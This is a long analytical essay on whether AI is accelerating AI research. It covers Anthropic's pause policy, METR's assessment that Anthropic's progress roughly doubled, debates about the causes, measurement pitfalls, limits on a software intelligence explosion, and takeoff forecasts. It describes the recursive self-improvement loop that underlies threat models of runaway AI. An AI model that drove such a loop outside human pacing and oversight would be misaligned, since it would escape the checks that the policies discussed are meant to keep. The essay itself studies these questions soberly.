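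In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

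A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month cycle by about 15% and double a two-week one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and considers a runaway that takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter in both cases because the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

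Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the network, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

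In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The response argues that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small.

In the estimate, delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run by 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 5–7% of that time, or two to three days. This would make sense if most progress comes from other improvement loops rather than from that run. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its existing models can keep helping with it. Any improvements found before January can go into the new run. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, six weeks of progress would make the later run about 11% more efficient.

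But the effect could also be small because the delay applies only to Anthropic. If another company is likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, the date barely changes even if pretraining limits the pace everywhere. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that pretraining matters little to the loop. In Davidson's second model, continuous retraining from a 100-day run makes an explosion take about three times as long. If that model is closer to the truth, six weeks without pretraining could set a company back by much more than a few days.

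## What measurements of AI research speed show

AI companies seldom publish their cycle times, so outsiders must infer from other evidence how much AI is speeding up research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. In the second half of 2026, METR was able to examine one of these companies more closely.

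### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models at no charge. It could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

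METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a benchmark trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

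The interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with these models on the graph, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument could be made from the released models alone.

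METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors probably helped in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

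The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

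Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reason to. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had called off a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

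### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The doubling coincided with a large increase in the use of AI for research, but other things changed too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, offers an explanation that needs no feedback loop. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, the year the first reasoning models appeared. These models learn through large-scale trial and error to work through a problem before answering. The acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which is visible from public ECI scores alone.

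Each company doubled its pace only once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gains from reasoning models, one might expect some company to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. A possible reading is that each doubling came from reasoning training, and that Anthropic got the benefit about a year later than OpenAI did.

The two explanations could both be partly right. METR acknowledges that other factors were at work in late 2025, and AI could have become the main cause since then. Comparing with OpenAI offers a way to distinguish the explanations, because OpenAI also has capable AI agents. If such agents can double the pace of research, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time.

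Another possibility is a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. METR's trend line for AECI climbs by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with a one-off jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also fits quite well. The slope would then be about 25 points a year. A jump could come from training an unusually large model, and it would not recur every year.

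Computing power complicates the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains the models, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to:

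labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both grow fourfold, software progress becomes four times as fast, but the labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the extra compute. Separating the effects of labour and compute matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. One could still credit AI with the whole acceleration, since Anthropic would not have bought as much compute without it.

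Doubting that AI caused the speed-up does not necessarily make an intelligence explosion less likely, as Davidson (2026) shows in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. If AI supplied the extra labour, the beginning of the loop is stronger than he had thought. If it did not, and hiring and experiment compute grew at their usual pace, then the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which raises the estimated returns to research.

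Davidson thinks METR's results are weaker evidence on whether a shortage of compute will stop the loop later. A doubled pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

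### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research.

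Anthropic has published its own estimates in a series of risk reports. In a May 2026 review of the February report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much the report relied on evidence outsiders can't see, including internal tests and a staff survey.

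The August report told the public that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was a firmer answer than the evidence allowed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

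In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing required to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It announced in a later amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress was already enough to reach the threshold of 2. The published data don't show whether this is right, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold and the result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, but the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than that average, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

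### From lines of code to research progress

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems. Code is easier to count than research, but this share is a poor guide to research speed because it doesn't show how much code people would have written without AI, or how much of their time coding used to take.

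Code output per person is more informative. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa worked out what the figure implies for research in an analysis for METR (2026). He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, and that AI gives no help with anything except code. One of the models he used is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

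research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The formula implies that researchers who divide their time optimally keep spending the same share on coding, so they do as much other work as before. If β is 50%, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The table shows how the result changes with β and with the amount of useful code. The lower amounts cover the case where AI writes longer or less valuable code than people do.

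| Time spent coding before AI | 8 times as much useful code | 4 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Kwa concluded that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and that this holds in all the standard models he tried. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Most of the doubt is about how much the extra code helps. If every piece of research needs a fixed ratio of code to other work, and coding used to take half the time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of research and the amount of code it can use. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that the ratio isn't fixed or that most of the extra code adds little. One comment on Kwa's analysis gives an example of the second case, a team that can test more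 product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because they still need compute for experiments and because some progress comes from larger training runs rather than research. Cotra estimates these losses by working backwards from METR's result. For AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast, with training compute growing as before, software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, she gets 4 to 9 times as much labour. When research goes faster, ideas also become harder to find sooner, so her guess for the present is about 10 times as much labour.

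The same assumptions can be applied to Kwa's figure. If researchers are 2.8 times as productive, software improves about 1.7 times as fast, and capabilities as a whole perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code therefore speeds up overall progress by perhaps half at most, even before allowing for padding in the code. METR measured a larger speed-up, so either AI helps a good deal with work other than coding, or something besides AI contributed.

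### What staff say

Some Anthropic staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her guess of 10. This agreement would be stronger evidence if such reports had been more accurate in the past.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the employees who used it most reported a median productivity gain of 2x and an average of more than 3x. The forum writer wunan suspected that these figures were inflated, and a reply cited an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. For Mythos, Anthropic reported a gain of about 4x. Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders couldn't tell what the number meant or how seriously Anthropic had carried out the survey. He still thinks that a careful survey is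 one of the best ways to measure acceleration inside AI companies, especially for models they haven't released.

The reported figures have risen from 2 to 4 to 12, but they come from different groups answering different questions, so they don't form a trend. METR's criticisms of the survey in the February risk report included its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

Reported speed-ups can also overstate the value that AI adds. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a set of charts in one hour instead of eight. The researcher can truthfully report an eightfold speed-up, but might never have made the charts without AI because they weren't worth a day's work. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May 2026 survey of people who use AI at work. Speed-ups can also understate the value, because they miss cases where AI lets someone take on more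 valuable work.

### Trends in what AI can do

Researchers can also look for acceleration in the finished models. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, used to double about every seven months, or roughly triple every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. The figure Tadepalli uses, a doubling every 131 days since 2023, is about sevenfold growth a year. Estimates of the current pace therefore differ considerably depending on the period they cover.

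Whichever figure is right, horizons have been growing faster, but AI doing research need not be the cause. The same analysis forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but they can't keep doing so once it is large. Horizons could also grow quickly while AI remained poor at choosing what to research, a skill METR's tasks barely test.

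Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well the curves predicted data that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the main cause.

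This is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because reasoning models came from a new training method and AI agents in 2024 were not good enough to have contributed much to that method. AI progress can double its pace because of ordinary research advances like this one.

Combined revenue for several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with sales of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third,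 although neither company's growth rate changes. The record of the best available models has a similar weakness, because the leading company changes.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the data on AI progress show diminishing returns, but his result depends on what he plots on each axis. The invented figures below show how the same progress can support opposite conclusions.

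| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research effort | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Index score | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Length of task AI can do (hours) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Points gained per unit of added effort | – | 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Hours gained per unit of added effort | – | 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 |

Each unit of effort adds far less than the one before when progress is measured in index points but more when it is measured in hours, and both calculations are correct.

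The ECI is like a chess rating in that a given gain in points multiplies the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark by a fixed factor. When the index rises linearly, the odds therefore grow exponentially. This is why a graph of index points against compute or money will nearly always seem to show diminishing returns. The same graph with a logarithmic scale for compute might show a straight line.

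For a software intelligence explosion, the measure that matters is A. If r is above 1 on that measure, a flattening curve on some other scale doesn't matter. Neither index points nor task lengths translate directly into A, so neither Naam's case that the loop will fizzle out nor the steep curves that people cite in reply show whether it will run away.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between errors. Suppose an AI system makes four errors in every 100 hours of work, and the number falls by one each year. The average time between errors starts at 25 hours, then rises to 33, 50 and 100. After four years the system makes no errors and the measure becomes infinite. On a graph this looks like a singularity, with growth accelerating towards a definite date, even though the number of errors fell by the same amount every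 year.

A model's METR time horizon would have no upper limit if the model could complete tasks of any length in more than half of its attempts. This might happen if the model got good enough at noticing and correcting its own mistakes, even if it were no better than people at any single step.

### What a short run of data can't settle

Suppose an undisputed measure of AI technology grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. These figures fit Ord's example of growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity by a finite date. They also fit the start of growth that does reach infinity by a finite date, and a temporary burst that ends in the fourth month. These possibilities differ only in later months, so the early figures can't be used to distinguish them.

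The AECI data are even less informative because they contain only one change of slope, from a straight line rising about 15 points a year to one rising about 29. On a scale where adding points multiplies the odds, this looks like a move from one exponential to a faster one. It supports the claim that AI progress has sped up. Evidence that the acceleration feeds on itself would require a slope that keeps rising while hiring and computing power grow no faster than usual.

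However, a constant slope wouldn't prove that AI had stopped adding to the pace. Cotra points out that when research speeds up, ideas get harder to find faster, while the number of human researchers grows about as quickly as before. AI therefore has to add more and more labour just to keep progress at its new speed. Its contribution could be growing rapidly even if AECI continued to climb at 29 points a year.

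Direct experiments would help more than longer trend lines. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster, each using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

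This design doesn't rely on people's impressions, and because the task is fixed, nobody can inflate the result by adding easy extra work. But it was a pilot with one well-defined task, and it compared two AI models without measuring how much faster either is than working without AI. It also counted only hours of human attention, leaving out time spent waiting for experiments. If METR repeated the study with every new generation of models, on harder problems, the results would show whether each generation speeds up researchers by more than the last.

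Companies could supply most of the other useful data from their own records. Separate figures for experiment compute and training compute would let researchers test Tadepalli's explanation. Figures for algorithmic efficiency, which METR saw but could not publish, would come closer to measuring A than any benchmark does. The dates when each new model starts doing research would show the cycle time. These data would be most useful from several companies, because if research sped up at each of them after capable agents arrived, the speed-up would be harder to explain as one company catching up.

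## How fast and how far an acceleration could go before it stops

An acceleration could bring a great deal of progress before it met any limit, even if it never headed towards infinity. Effective training compute, which counts better software as extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, a pace that would multiply it by 10 billion in ten years. If AI made AI research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, the same growth would take one year. The doubling time would fall once, from 3.6 months to 11 days, and growth would remain exponential. At that pace, the six years of progress between OpenAI's GPT-2 and o3 models would take just over seven months.

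Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If the stock of chips stays fixed, a tenfold speed-up in software would therefore produce only about five years of overall progress in one year. To fit a decade of overall progress into a year, software would have to improve twenty times as fast as before.

### What is known about the ceilings

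The most important limit on a software intelligence explosion is how good software can get on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit in Forethought's paper by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. On these figures, AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

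They then list ways in which human learning falls short of the best possible learning, and guess what AI could gain by avoiding each one.

| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| too little experience for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| little time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| poor-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| physical constraints on the brain | 3 to 100 times |
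| no one person has all the best human genes | 3 to 10 times |
| a learning method that evolution found by blind search | 3 to 30 times |
| people can share ideas only through language | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 7,000 and 90 trillion times the starting efficiency. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 billion because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, reaching that ceiling would take 6 to 16 years. If progress were ten times faster throughout, it would take 7 to 19 months.

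The first row contributes most to the upper figure, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from applying a rule for training language models to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Nobody knows whether the brain follows that rule, and counting experience differently would change the result greatly. Even the lower estimate of a millionfold gain is far more than the 6,930-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found between 2012 and 2023.

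Physics also limits how much computation chips can do with a given amount of power. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit), so a data centre that draws a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Present chips use far more energy than this minimum, so companies will probably run short of electricity, cooling or memory bandwidth long before their chips approach it. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) takes the lowest of the limits on power, memory and data connections as the ceiling on how fast a facility can process information.

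A shortage of training data is harder to express as a single number. In some learning problems, the avoidable error shrinks at best in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the limit is the tenth root, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much. AI can generate more data, but Jafari and colleagues count each generated example as only a fraction of a real one. If the fraction is a tenth, a company that generates ten times as much data as it has collected only doubles its effective supply. The fraction is probably much higher in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

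Some problems have a best possible answer that still isn't very good. For example, no system, however intelligent, can expect to predict more than half of fair coin flips correctly. Once a system reaches such a limit on a task, its answers can't improve, though it may become faster or cheaper to run.

### When limited power or data rules out a runaway

A ceiling on power might seem to rule out infinite growth by itself. Jafari and colleagues show that it doesn't. In their model, capability I can rise no faster than

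dI/dt = Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the rate at which the available power, memory and data connections let a facility process information. Φ(I) is how much each unit of processing adds to capability when capability has already reached I. A finite date is impossible if total processing up to every date is finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I. (The exact condition on Φ is that the integral of 1/Φ is infinite, the same test that Ord uses.)

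Suppose processing power is fixed so that φ is always 1, time is measured in years, and capability I starts at 1. If Φ(I) = I, capability grows 2.7-fold every year and is always finite. If Φ(I) = I², capability reaches infinity after exactly one year because the system makes better and better use of the same processing power.

In the growth model with AI labour and fixed chips, the condition on Φ holds only if r is 1 or less, and people already dispute whether it is. Someone who thinks r is above 1 has no reason to accept that a power cap would prevent a runaway in the model, although a real runaway would still hit the software ceiling.

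Limited data raises the same difficulty. Jafari and colleagues multiply computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency together, each raised to a power, so more of one can always make up for a shortage of another. A fixed supply of data then prevents a runaway only if the remaining feedback is weak enough. If nothing could replace data, the limit would be much stricter, but their formula excludes this.

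One of the paper's worked cases also seems to be mistaken. In it, investment in chips goes to infinity by a finite date, and the paper concludes that capability stays finite as long as Φ grows no faster than I. But if investment φ(t) is 1/(1 − t) and Φ(I) = I, capability is also 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. The problem disappears in a more realistic version, where limits on borrowing keep investment from growing faster than exponentially.

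Jafari and colleagues propose testing for a runaway by measuring, in real data, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A sustained figure above 1% would be a warning. The result depends on where the capability scale starts, although they say it doesn't. If a quantity grows exponentially, its rate of growth doubles as it goes from 1 to 2, and the test gives a figure of 1%. If 9 is added to every value, the rate doubles as the quantity goes from 10 to 11, and the test gives about 7%, a strong warning even though the growth is still exponential. Most capability indexes have an arbitrary zero, so the test is unsafe to use on them.

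Their own preferred scale has a different problem. It has a maximum, so capability measured on it can never become infinite, however much power is available. The scale measures how close a model's errors are to the lowest possible level. A model whose errors are eight times that level can gain at most about 2.1 units (the natural logarithm of 8).

### A simulation of the software explosion

How much progress could fit into a year depends on its pace as well as its ceilings. Forethought's simulation starts when AI replaces a company's researchers and supplies 900 times as much labour, the same figure as in its survey. The stock of chips stays fixed. Any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers counts as one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, which makes a year of overall progress equal to eight doublings.

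Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much adding parallel labour speeds up research. The returns, r, fall by the same amount with every doubling and reach zero at the ceiling.

With every input at its median, the result is close to a constant speed-up. The first doubling takes about 11 days. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about 15 doublings. By then progress is only about a third faster than at the start, and it slows from there. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress, compared with 4 years if the initial speed had never changed.

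The table shows what the same equations give for the first year when one input changes and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Range (median) | Years of progress at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial speed-up of software | 2 to 32 times (8) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| returns, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 | 11 |
| distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years (11) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

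The returns affect the result most, followed by the initial speed-up. When the returns are at the high end, software reaches the ceiling within the year, and nearly all of the 11 years of progress happens in the first three months. The ceiling has little effect on the typical result but a large effect on the extreme ones. In 40% of the simulated cases, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so those cases can't produce ten years of progress whatever the other inputs are. Davidson and Houlden consider the distance to the ceiling especially uncertain.

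The simulation runs many times, each time drawing all four inputs at random from their ranges. In a second version, AI's help builds up over five years before full automation, so the simulation starts further from the ceiling and with higher returns.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months | Within a year, gradual start | Within four months, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
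| at least 3 years | 57% | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| at least 10 years | 18% | 12% | 32% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure in their estimates seriously. They think thirty years of progress in one year would need either a ceiling of about 10^30 or an entirely new kind of AI.

Three years of progress multiplies effective compute by a thousand, and six years multiplies it by a million. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. By that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superhuman ones.

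Newer evidence can improve the estimate of one input, the initial speed-up. Surveys, interviews and a simple economic model gave estimates of 10 to 28 times, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. The bottom of their range, 2 times, now looks too low. Cotra interprets METR's results as showing that software at Anthropic already improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it used to, with people still doing much of the research.

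Two other assumptions are harder to check. The simulation sets σ at 1, so a shortage of chips slows research but never caps it. It also assumes that returns decline steadily until software reaches its limit. Returns could instead collapse much earlier, if further gains needed huge experiments, or hold up until software was within a factor of ten of the limit.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

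Davidson and Houlden ask what happens after full automation, without saying when it will come. The AI Futures Project tries to forecast both when it will come and what will follow. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. By a rough calculation, Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario.

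The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined the group's forecasts into one simulation. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks and gets better at choosing research directions. This speeds up software progress, which increases effective compute further. The simulation also includes trends in human labour and chip supply. Its first milestone is the automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

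Forecast dates for full coding automation have moved a long way in both directions. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put it about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model predicted less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

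One reason for the instability is that the model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. It points out that one parameter in the larger model, which sets whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could shift the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reduced this dependence by adding two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the gain, which is the multiple minus 1, doubled every five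 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date is May 2028. If it doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

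The August revision also slowed the AI Futures Project's predicted takeoff somewhat. The model now simulates the training run that turns better software into a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown steps, which must happen one after another, would stretch the takeoff to at least six months. The model still leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips, and Halstead thinks including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

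The forecast dates moved again three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the original scenario. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

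This is a large revision to base on one company, and AI's share of the speed-up is in dispute. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and if AI caused 80% of that gain, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are hard to score before one happens, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of shorter-range AI forecasts with the results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

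Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

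*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's year-long takeoff would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, so a scenario that many readers considered extreme turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts.

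This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress will soon return to a slower trend. Todd says he made that mistake by setting his early forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. But many of the misses probably share this cause, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. They also concern what AI could do while people still ran the research, so they didn't test whether returns stay high after full automation or how far away the software ceiling is.

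Correcting for past errors can also go wrong. Lifland's first model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown problems with the model. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected a superhuman researcher, which is more advanced than a superhuman coder, in 2027.

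## From faster AI research to change in the wider world

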